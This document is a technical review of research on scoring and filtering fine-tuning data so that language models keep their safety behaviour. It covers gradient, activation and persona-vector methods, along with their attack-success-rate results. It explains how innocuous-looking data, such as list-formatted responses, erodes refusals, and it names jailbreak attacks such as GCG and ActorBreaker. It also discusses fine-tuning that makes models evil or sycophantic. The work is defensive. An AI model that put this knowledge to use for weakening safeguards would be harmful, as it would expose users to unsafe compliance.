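Most later work builds on a concentration test by He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?* They took Alpaca and Dolly, dropped anything with harmful or safety-related keywords, and looked for the 100 remaining examples most likely to weaken Llama-2-7b-Chat. As reference points, or anchors, they used ten instructions about illegal activities, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, such as a refusal. If $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the two sets, the score of a training example $z$ is

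$$s(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

As in TracIn, each product estimates how much a training step on $z$ would lower the loss on that set of answers, so the difference estimates whether the step favours harmful answers over refusals. Suppose example A scores 0.30 against the harmful anchors and 0.28 against the safe ones, while example B scores 0.12 and −0.03. A helps with both kinds of answer, perhaps because it is fluent English, so its difference is only 0.02. B's difference is 0.15, so it ranks as more dangerous even though it scores lower against the harmful anchors. He and colleagues scaled the gradients to equal length and computed them on only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually determine whether a model answers or refuses.

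They also tried a simpler method that compares activations at the last token of each response. It selects examples close to the harmful anchors and uses no safe anchors. The table gives the attack success rate on 520 harmful instructions, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
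| 100 examples chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The rate was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples, so the selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as harmful ones. The figure of over 70% came from the activation method, although Reddy and colleagues attribute it to gradients.

The gradient score needed the safe anchors to work. With harmful anchors alone, fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 46.6%, and the 100 lowest-ranked gave 53.1%, so the ranking failed to identify the examples that most weakened refusals. With both sets of anchors, the rates were 66.5% and 3.8%. On Dolly, ranking with harmful anchors alone reversed the intended order, with 4.9% for the top examples and 47.9% for the bottom.

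The activation method failed similarly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its top 100 examples gave 18.3% and its bottom 100 gave 47.3%. The two-sided gradient score ordered the same data correctly, with 53.4% for the top and 19.4% for the bottom. He et al. concluded that gradients were the more dependable signal, but they had not given the activation method any safe anchors.

### Scores from a single layer

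Later researchers supplied that missing comparison and chose the layer more carefully. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, call their method LARF. It starts by looking for the layer that most affects refusals. They wrote 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about how to "kill time", because a model's decision to refuse these is easily tipped either way. They then strengthened or weakened one layer at a time, by multiplying its weights by $1+\alpha$ or $1-\alpha$, and counted refusals. The layer's sensitivity is

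$$k=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{\text{refusals when strengthened}-\text{refusals when weakened}}{\alpha}$$

In Llama 3 8B, layer 13 had the highest value, 370. This corresponds to a difference of 37 refusals for a 10% change in the weights, or 74 for a 20% change. LARF then scores each training example's activation at that layer by its cosine similarity to the average harmful answer minus its cosine similarity to the average refusal.

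In a concentration test with 1,000 Alpaca examples, those selected by LARF raised Llama 3's attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests, from 11.3% to 52.0%. Examples chosen by He and colleagues' gradient score raised it to 49.0%, and random examples to 25.0%. With Llama 3.1, the rate was 49.5% for LARF and 11.0% for the gradient score, which was lower than for random examples. LARF was also faster, scoring Alpaca in half an hour on one GPU, while computing the gradients took three hours on four.

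In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first examined how fine-tuning on harmless data changes a model's internals. A fine-tuned Llama 3 still represented harmful and harmless prompts differently, but its activations on harmful prompts had moved towards those that accompany compliance. This suggests that the model still detects the harm but complies anyway.

They therefore score examples along a compliance direction. To find it, they take 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and subtract the average activations on the refusals from those on the compliant answers. Each training example gets the score

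$$\big(h(\text{training response})-h(\text{model's own response})\big)\cdot v$$

where $h$ is the average activation over a response and $v$ is the compliance direction, scaled to length 1. This is a projection difference, the same kind of quantity that researchers use with persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits. A high score means that the training response is more compliant than what the model would have written. Generating the model's own response to every prompt is slow, so Zhang and colleagues substitute the activation at the last token of the prompt.

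They checked this shortcut by comparing each dataset's average score with a language model's ratings of how compliant its responses were, and found correlations above 0.9. But they built those datasets from clear acceptances and clear refusals, so the check doesn't show that the shortcut ranks individual Alpaca examples correctly.

DataShield picks its layer without altering any weights. For each layer, it computes the share of variation along the compliance direction that lies between compliant answers and refusals rather than within each group, and it keeps the layer with the highest share. This gave layers 14, 14 and 19 for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. LARF's quite different procedure gave almost the same layers (13, 13 and 18).

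Averaging over a whole response can weaken the signal, because most words in a harmful answer are ordinary. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* identifies these neutral tokens as a source of noise. Its method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces their effect in both the training examples and the unsafe targets before comparing them. The paper reports significant improvements in filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias. A careful reader could recognise much of that material from its content, so it is unclear how much the method would help with data that looks as harmless as Alpaca.

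### Why a damaging subset may not be worth removing

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 do five units of damage each and the other 9,000 do one unit each. Suppose also that the attack success rate rises in proportion to total damage until it reaches 80% at 5,000 units, and then stays there. A model trained on the 1,000 worst examples receives 5,000 units and reaches 80%, while one trained on 1,000 random examples receives about 1,400 units and reaches 22%, so a perfect ranking clearly passes the concentration test. But the same ranking has no effect in the removal test, because removing the 1,000 worst examples reduces the total damage from 14,000 units to 9,000, which still gives a rate of 80%.

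An example's effect may also depend on the examples around it. A hundred lists in a row can teach a model to start every answer with "1.", while the same lists scattered through a varied dataset may not. A filter can also remove examples of refusals along with the damaging ones, which would make the model less safe.

Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on the same datasets. In the removal test, they took 10,000 examples and removed the 2,000 with the highest DataShield scores. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4.

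| Model and dataset | Before training | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 flagged examples | 10,000 unfiltered | 8,000 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 63.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 91.0% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 47.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 84.8% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
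| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

Filtering helped in every row, but the size of the benefit was largely unrelated to the concentration result. Llama 3 on Dolly had the strongest concentration result, at 91%, but still complied with 60% of the requests after filtering. Qwen2.5 on Alpaca had the weakest concentration result and benefited most from filtering.

In the removal experiment, Zhang and colleagues did not compare their results with random removal or a text classifier, and they did not test capability. They also tested Qwen2.5 on Dolly, but the unfiltered figures match another method's Llama 3 figures to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. The lack of a random control probably doesn't invalidate the result, since a fall of 35 points is far more than random removal has achieved elsewhere.

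Li and colleagues did include that control, and the benefits they found were much smaller. They removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples from datasets for programming, medical questions and mathematics, then fine-tuned three models on each. Compared with random removal, LARF lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 6 points in four of the nine cases and by less than 1 point in the other five. In further tests on the medical data, the rate for Llama 3 70B was 56.5% with random removal and 55.8% with LARF, while for Qwen2.5 72B it was 26.3% with random removal and 20.3% with LARF.

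The two-sided gradient score performed worse. Removing the examples it flagged left models less safe than random removal did in three of the nine cases. For Llama 3.1 on the medical data, the rate was 20.5%, compared with 11.0% after random removal.

Part of the gap between the two papers must come from the data and the training, because LARF itself did much better in Zhang and colleagues' removal test, where it cut Llama 3.1's rate on Alpaca from 61.8% to 39.5%. General instructions damaged the models badly, so filtering could help more. Li and colleagues also trained fewer of each model's weights in their removal test.

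SEAL, a method published in 2025, is designed for removing examples. It learns a weight for each training example, adjusting the weights so that a model trained on the weighted data also does well on a separate safe dataset. This accounts for interactions between examples, but it requires a separate training run, which took six hours on eight GPUs for Alpaca. Li and colleagues report identical attack success rates for training on SEAL's 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked examples, for every model and dataset, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. In their removal test, SEAL beat random removal in five of nine cases.

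### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues ran the largest removal test so far on Tulu 3, a public dataset of nearly a million examples. As targets, they used 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a collection of answers with safety labels, and grouped them into clusters. They scored each training example by its gradient's similarity to the nearest cluster and removed the highest-scoring fifth. They then fine-tuned four models on the remaining data, called SafeTulu, with three random seeds each.

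They also trained on the full dataset and on three other versions with 20% removed. For the first version, they removed random examples, and for the second, they removed those that He and colleagues' two-sided score ranked highest. For the third, Qwen 3 8B rated the safety of every example from 0 to 5, and they removed the fifth it rated least safe. The table gives attack success rates under GCG. This attack uses access to a model's weights to find a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply.

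| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | Language-model judge | Two-sided gradient score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for all four models. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is the relative drop from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen. For the largest model, SafeTulu's rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than random removal's and 1.7 points lower than the judge's.

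The second attack, ActorBreaker, spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. SafeTulu again had the lowest rate each time, but its rates were still between 36% and 43%, 3 to 7 points below those from training on the full dataset. These results suggest that filtering makes models somewhat harder to attack but isn't enough as the only defence.

SafeTulu's one-sided score did much better than the two-sided one, which is surprising because the one-sided version failed badly in 2024. The two filters differ in several ways, including the use of clusters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the safe anchors. Testing a version of SafeTulu with safe anchors would help isolate it.

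### Comparison with text judges

Reddy and colleagues also varied the amount of data removed, using Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives GCG attack success rates.

| Share removed | Language-model judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10%, the two filters differ by only 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The gradient filter has a clear advantage at 20%, but random tie-breaking could explain the judge's failure there. The judge has only six possible ratings, which produces many ties, and Reddy and colleagues broke them at random. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different parts of Tulu 3, covering mathematics, code, tables and science. They take this uniformity as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content, but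 random tie-breaking would also produce it. If so, the judge singled out only about 5% of the dataset, and roughly three-quarters of what it removed was chosen at random. Consistent with this, its result at 20% was close to that of random removal, at 39.0% against 40.0%.

The gradient filter therefore has a practical advantage, because it can still rank examples that a judge rates equally harmless. But the experiment does not show that the filter beats a good judge. The judge's instructions covered problems like profanity, illegal activity and unqualified medical advice, but not features that might weaken refusals, such as unusually direct answers. A finer scale would also have reduced the ties.

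In Zhang and colleagues' concentration tests, a text classifier also found harmful examples better than the reputation of such classifiers suggests. They ranked examples by how likely Llama Guard, a moderation model, judged them to be unsafe. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 top-ranked Dolly examples gave an attack success rate of 82.5% on DirectHarm4, compared with 81.5% for LARF's ranking and 91.0% for DataShield's. Llama Guard beat LARF in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Dolly is evidently less harmless than it is thought to be, since one of DataShield's top-ranked examples explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school. Llama Guard did not help identify the safest examples. Training Llama 3 on its 1,000 lowest-ranked Dolly examples gave a rate of 66.8%, compared with 2.0% for DataShield's.

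*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tested the effect of removing only the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe. In one setting, the retrained model was safer when LESS, which uses an internal signal, chose the examples than when WildGuard, another text classifier, did.

### Lists, arithmetic and failed tools

He et al. noticed that many of the flagged examples were lists or mathematics. With anchors about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list. With anchors about hate speech, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions. Training on 100 random Alpaca lists gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and training on 100 random mathematics questions gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds. A keyword search could therefore find much of the damaging data without using any internal signal.

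He and colleagues then tested whether format was a cause by rewriting the responses in 100 random examples as lists, sometimes just by adding "1." at the start. The rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such examples change the first few words of a model's response, so that it begins "1. The first step is" instead of "I'm sorry, but". A developer might therefore do better to vary the format of some responses than to delete them.

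LARF also flags lists disproportionately: they make up 28% of Alpaca but between 52% and 87% of LARF's top 1,000 examples, depending on the model. These responses averaged more than 330 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. DataShield also favours long answers. In Dolly, it gave high scores to brainstorming and open-ended questions, and low scores to classification and questions about a supplied passage. Refusals tend to be short, so both methods may partly be measuring length. Nobody has tested whether they still work among responses of equal length.

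SafeTulu's filter removes different kinds of examples. Those it removed were clearly shorter than those it kept in six of the eleven main parts of Tulu 3, and longer in only two. In one mathematics collection, it removed examples with a Python error message at 1.7 times the average rate. In another part, it removed simple requests to write a Python function at a similarly high rate, while it tended to keep problems with explicit algebra. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, and that failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems may be neglected causes of damage. They stress that these patterns are only suggestive. To test the idea about tool failures, they propose removing only the examples with error messages and retraining.

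The filter also removed many refusals. It removed 39% of one collection of safety training data and 41% of another, about twice the overall rate. One of the removed examples is a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. This is to be expected from a one-sided score, because a refusal shares its subject with the unsafe targets. Removing refusals may also explain why safety got worse again when the share of data removed rose from 20% to 40%.

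Format and directness thus matter more than subject across the methods, but the results for length conflict. This could be partly due to the datasets, since Tulu 3 is very different from Alpaca and Dolly. The LARF, DataShield and SafeTulu studies do not report how many flagged examples the methods share, which would be easy to measure.

### Transfer between models

A small model can, to some extent, score the data for a large one. He et al. used Llama-2-7b-Chat's activations to choose 100 Alpaca examples, then trained other models on them. Llama 3 8B reached an attack success rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% when trained on random examples. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%. The effect was smaller in models less similar to Llama-2-7b-Chat.

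SafeTulu is stronger evidence because it involves removing data. The scores all came from one small Qwen model, yet the filtered data helped Llama and Olmo models as well as a larger Qwen. In the insecure-code experiment, by contrast, swapping the two models' misaligned replies inverted Qwen's signal. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general malice is more indirect, and so depends more on the model.

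The selected examples vary more between models than the benefits do. LARF's top 1,000 Alpaca examples included 516 lists for Llama 3 and 872 for Llama 3.1, so at least 356 examples differ between these two closely related models.

### The cost in capability

Removing a fifth of the data did little harm to performance. In Li and colleagues' tests of programming, medical questions and mathematics, scores after removal with LARF were within 0.7 points of scores after random removal. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on SafeTulu, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 68.5% to 67.5%, while accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning rose from 29.3% to 31.6%. The smaller models' results are less informative because their scores on medical questions were close to guessing. Random removal also did little harm, so Tulu 3 apparently contains more data than these models need. Removing data from a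 small, specialised dataset might reduce performance more.

A model can also appear safer because it has started to refuse harmless requests. SafeTulu did not consistently have this effect. Compared with training on the full dataset, three models refused slightly fewer harmless requests and Olmo refused slightly more.

The concern is more serious for a developer who keeps only the examples with the safest scores. Training on LARF's or DataShield's 1,000 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples lowered attack success rates on DirectHarm4 to between 0% and 1.5%, well below those of the original models. Both methods give low scores to responses that resemble refusals, and Alpaca contains some refusals, which He and colleagues had removed. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how often the resulting models refuse harmless requests.

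## Scoring data along a concept direction

DataShield's compliance direction is one case of a more general technique. Researchers can build a direction for many of the traits they can describe, then measure how far each training response lies along it. The best-known version comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which focuses on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). The paper tests the technique on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

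### Extracting a persona vector

The procedure starts from a trait's name and a short description. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which adapts the method, a strong language model first writes five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. System prompts are instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts, and in each pair one encourages the trait and the other discourages it. Half of the questions are for extracting the vector and half are for evaluation.

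The model under study answers each extraction question ten times under each system prompt, which gives up to 1,000 answers per side. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that match their prompt, so an answer that stays kind despite an "evil" prompt drops out. For each remaining answer, they average the activations at one layer over the response tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the means of the two groups:

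$$v=\bar a_{\text{trait}}-\bar a_{\text{opposite}}$$

To check that the vector affects behaviour, researchers at Anthropic added it to the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. The evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. These results show that each direction can produce its trait, but the direction may also contain other things.

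### Projection difference

Projection difference works as it does in DataShield, with a persona vector $v$ of length 1 in place of the compliance direction. If $a(x,y)$ is the average activation over a training response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the model's own response before fine-tuning, the score is

$$\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big)\cdot v$$

Suppose activations had only three numbers and the sycophancy direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0). A training response with the average activation (2, 1, 3) has a projection of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. If the model's own response has the activation (1, 0.5, 4), its projection is 1.0, so the projection difference is 1.0. The third number also differs between the responses, but it doesn't affect the projections because the direction's third component is 0. The table gives two more examples.

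| Example | Projection of training response | Projection of model's own response | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |

B has the most flattering response, but the model would have flattered the user almost as much without training. C's response is close to neutral, whereas the model would normally have contradicted the user bluntly. Projection difference therefore ranks C first, though a judge who sees only the training text would probably worry most about B.

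### Predicting trait changes

Anthropic's researchers generated datasets that induce unwanted traits, some indirectly. One contained wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and a model trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Projection difference predicted well, before any training, which traits each dataset would induce. However, the researchers had designed these datasets to change the model's character. Ordinary datasets would probably cause smaller shifts, which are harder to predict.

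They also scored individual examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. They fine-tuned models separately on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and random examples. Compared with random examples, the high-scoring ones strengthened the trait and the low-scoring ones typically weakened it. The pattern persisted after a language model removed the examples that openly displayed the trait.

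Some high-scoring examples would not have worried most readers, and a language-model judge did not flag them. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector. Examples of a model answering an underspecified question encouraged hallucination, plausibly because they train the model to guess what the user meant. A judge might have found these too if someone had thought to tell it to look for answers to vague questions.

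The models in this experiment trained on groups of examples, so the result shows that the ranking is right on average but provides little evidence about any single example. The experiment also tested the effect of concentrating the highest-scoring examples, which is weak evidence that removing them from a full dataset would help.

### From influence functions to a projection

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a response's position along a direction should predict the effect of training on that response. The paper starts with the influence function and simplifies it to projection difference.

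An ordinary influence score measures a training example's effect on the loss of a sample response, and that response has many features unrelated to the trait. In one of their tests, the sample was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence replaces the loss with $f_v(x')=v\cdot a(x')$, the activation on the test text $x'$ along the direction. The score for a training example $z$ becomes

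$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

The score is positive when training on $z$ increases the activation along $v$. (Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign here, but a high score means a stronger trait only with it.) For the answer about revenge, this score pointed to training data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The replacement assumes that a single direction at one layer captures the trait. It also leaves out the layers above that one, because their weights don't affect its activations. If fine-tuning changes only how later layers use the same activation, Concept Influence will miss the change.

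The next simplification sets the Hessian to the identity matrix, as TracIn does. The score then no longer discounts changes to weights that the rest of the training data strongly constrains. What remains is a dot product of two gradients, and the chain rule splits each of them. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the activation on $x$ changes with each weight. Then

$$I_v(z)\approx-v^{\top}M\,\nabla_a\ell(z),\qquad M=J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}$$

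where $\nabla_a\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation instead of the weights. The matrix $M$ describes how a weight change that suits the training example carries over to the test text.

Kowal and colleagues then also replace $M$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$. This assumes that training shifts the activations on every text in the direction that would lower the loss on the training example. The formula no longer includes the test text, so it can't measure how well the effects of training transfer to that text. This is a serious limitation for emergent misalignment, where the puzzle is why training on code or arithmetic affects unrelated conversations.

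They derive projection difference by replacing $-\nabla_a\ell(z)$ with $a(x,y)-a(x,y')$. They reason that a large loss gradient means the model's own response is far from the training response, so training has to move the activations from the former towards the latter. This is a plausible heuristic, and they describe the relation as approximate. But during training the model processes the tokens of $y$, so its average activation is already $a(x,y)$. The negative gradient is the direction in which to change that activation to make the next tokens more likely, and this need not be the direction from $a(x,y')$ to $a(x,y)$.

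Research on subliminal learning shows that the replacement can lose the signal entirely. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, writes unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A "student" that starts as a copy of the same original model picks up the trait by training on the lists. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, steered teachers to prefer an animal and ran the original model on the numbers the teachers wrote. The model's average gradients correlated with the steering vector, but they found no such correlation in its activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found that the gradients on such data have a small but consistent component along the steering vector.

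Finally, dropping the model's own response leaves the projection $v\cdot a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the Vector Filter. It needs only one forward pass per example, but it ignores what the model would have written. In the table above, it would rank B first.

The simplifications save a lot of time. The table gives the time to score 1,000 examples and the estimated time for all of Tulu 3 at the same speed.

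| Method | 1,000 examples | All of Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 seconds | 15 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 37 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 13 days |

The time for Concept Influence excludes estimating the Hessian. Ordinary influence functions took about as long, at 1,161 seconds. Reddy and colleagues used a faster gradient method that omits the Hessian and computes gradients for only the last four blocks. It processed the whole dataset in about an hour on eight processors.

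### Retraining after removal

Kowal and colleagues compared the three methods and ordinary influence functions on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was flawed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to evil or sycophancy, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and retrained. A language-model judge scored the trait in the resulting models from 0 to 100.

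In Qwen, removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the evil trait for every dataset, and Concept Influence worked best throughout. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1, and the model trained on the selected subset scored roughly ten times as high.

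The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions. On medical advice and opinions, they were better than ordinary influence functions at finding the data that made Qwen evil. On the mathematics data, projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and the plain projection sometimes failed completely. One would expect this after replacing $M$ with the identity matrix, because wrong arithmetic makes a model evil only through the transfer that $M$ describes.

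The results were less uniform in the other settings. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference beat Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice. For Llama, all the direction-based methods did better than ordinary influence functions, and the plain projection worked well. Insecure code did not misalign Llama, so there was nothing to filter out. Rankings from the three direction-based methods agreed more with each other than rankings from the two that need little compute agreed with those from ordinary influence functions, which suggests that the choice of target matters a great deal.

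In these tests, Concept Influence used replies from the fine-tuned model as its test texts, so a developer who filters data this way must first train the misaligned model. Projection difference and the plain projection need only the original model.

A text classifier could probably have found most of the flawed halves. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, a text classifier, distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence scores that approximate the Hessian. A developer with such a classifier could remove nearly all the bad advice.

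Influence scores were more useful for ranking examples that were all bad. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then removed a fifth of the examples using various methods and retrained, with 12 runs per method. Their target combined the gradients of the misaligned model's good and bad replies with opposite signs, rather than using a concept direction. This cancels features common to both kinds of reply, much as safe anchors do.

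| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The bad examples clearly differ in their effect, yet removing the worst fifth lowered misalignment by only five points. Training on the least influential examples alone still misaligned the model. Paulo and colleagues could not determine what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by a judge's ranking of such properties affected misalignment less than selecting them by influence score.

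The ranking also depended on the model. For automotive advice, scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering generally worked best with scores from the model being trained, so developers should be cautious about reusing another model's scores.

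Kowal and colleagues also tested real data from OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of dialogues written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Base on all the English dialogues raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions in conversation, from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Selecting data with the plain projection worked best. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that the projection ranked safest, the model still scored 67 on MT-Bench, and its evil score was 0.8.

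Some of that improvement probably comes from training on less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of data. All the evil scores are also very low on a scale of 100. Still, the method that needed the least compute performed best. One reason may be that this was a base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so its own responses may have been too erratic to serve as a useful baseline.

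Even a successful filter may leave the concept in the model. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, an early study of image classifiers, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) removed the 10,000 training images that contributed most to a concept such as "snake" and retrained the model. Probes detected the concept as accurately as before. Filtering fine-tuning data is even less likely to erase a concept, because the model usually learned it during its original training.

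### Responses the model would already have written

Projection difference scores a flattering response near zero if the model would have flattered the user anyway. This fits supervised fine-tuning, where training on random samples of the model's own answers has no consistent effect because their gradients cancel out on average.

But most models do not give the same kind of answer every time. Suppose a model flatters the user in half of its answers to a prompt, and flattering answers have a projection of 3 while the others have a projection of 1. A flattering training response then gets a projection difference of 0 if the model's sampled answer is flattering and 2 if it is not. Averaging over many samples would give a baseline of 2 and a difference of 1. The averaged score is more sensible, because training only on flattering answers would push the model from flattering half the time towards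 flattering every time. The noise from using a single sample largely averages out over a dataset, but it can badly distort the score of an individual example.

DataShield (Zhang et al.) avoids this sampling noise with a shortcut, using the activation at the end of the prompt as the baseline. But this compares the response with the model's state before it has written anything.

There is some evidence that the baseline helps. Kowal and colleagues hypothesize that projection difference did well on sycophancy because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, with a score of about 5%. If so, the baseline would separate examples that increase sycophancy from those that match what the model already does.

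A score near zero does not mean that an example is desirable. If a model already flatters users too much, removing only the high-scoring examples will leave the problem in place. To correct it, a developer needs examples with strongly negative scores, like those that typically weakened the trait in Anthropic's experiment.

### Topic, style or trait

A persona vector is computed by comparing two sets of texts, so anything that tends to differ between them can become part of it. Evil answers may mention weapons more often than kind ones, or sound more dramatic. Unlike plain projection, projection difference removes some of the effect of such differences, because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

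Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a stricter comparison. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read each response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations could come only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf found a small set of persona directions in each of four subjects, and built comparable sets for style and topic.

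The shared persona directions overlapped with style at 0.182 and with topic at 0.097, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Random directions would overlap at about 0.0016, and persona directions from different subjects overlapped at 0.513 on average. On this evidence, the persona directions are mostly distinct from topic and style but have some stylistic component. An ordinary persona vector could contain more of both topic and style, because the two sets of responses used to compute it use different words.

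Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the directions encode more than broad misalignment.

Related traits can be hard to separate. *PERSONA*, a 2026 study of steering, reports a cosine similarity of 0.751 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable", and 0.635 between those for "outgoing" and "careless". A filter against carelessness might therefore remove a lot of data that is merely outgoing. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) finds signs that persona vectors partly overlap with refusal. Adding these vectors during training mostly improved safety, except for the sycophancy vector in Llama. Filtering along these directions could also change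 how often a model refuses, so developers should measure refusals as well as the target trait.

Even a direction that controls the trait can give high scores to harmless data. Vetter and colleagues chose the web documents about villains because they strongly activated persona features that control misalignment. Only retraining could reveal that these documents did not reliably misalign models. The features responded to the content, but perhaps a story about a villain does not teach a model to answer users like one.

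### Harms without a direction

The pipeline can build a vector for a trait only if someone has named the trait and the model displays it when prompted. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to produce a usable direction for some traits. The researchers recovered such a direction by extracting it from a related fine-tuned model and transferring it. A developer without such a model would lack a direction for the kind of behaviour that safety training suppresses.

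A developer can build directions for many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a list of 240 traits and keeps those for which the contrasting prompts produce clearly different behaviour. Once the developer has the activations for a dataset, checking another trait takes only one more dot product per example. But with hundreds of correlated directions, some examples will score high on something by chance, and the developer still has to find out which scores matter.

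A direction for a topic may miss a preference about that topic. Hadley and Gultepe made their cat vector from the model's activations when it was asked to talk about cats. When a steered teacher had written the numbers used to train the student, the student's activations shifted along this vector. When the teacher had instead received a system prompt, the student came to prefer cats at least as strongly, but its activations did not shift that way. Blank and colleagues, using different models, did find a matching shift in students of prompted teachers, but they had made their vector from the effect of the system prompt itself. This difference in vectors may explain the conflicting results.

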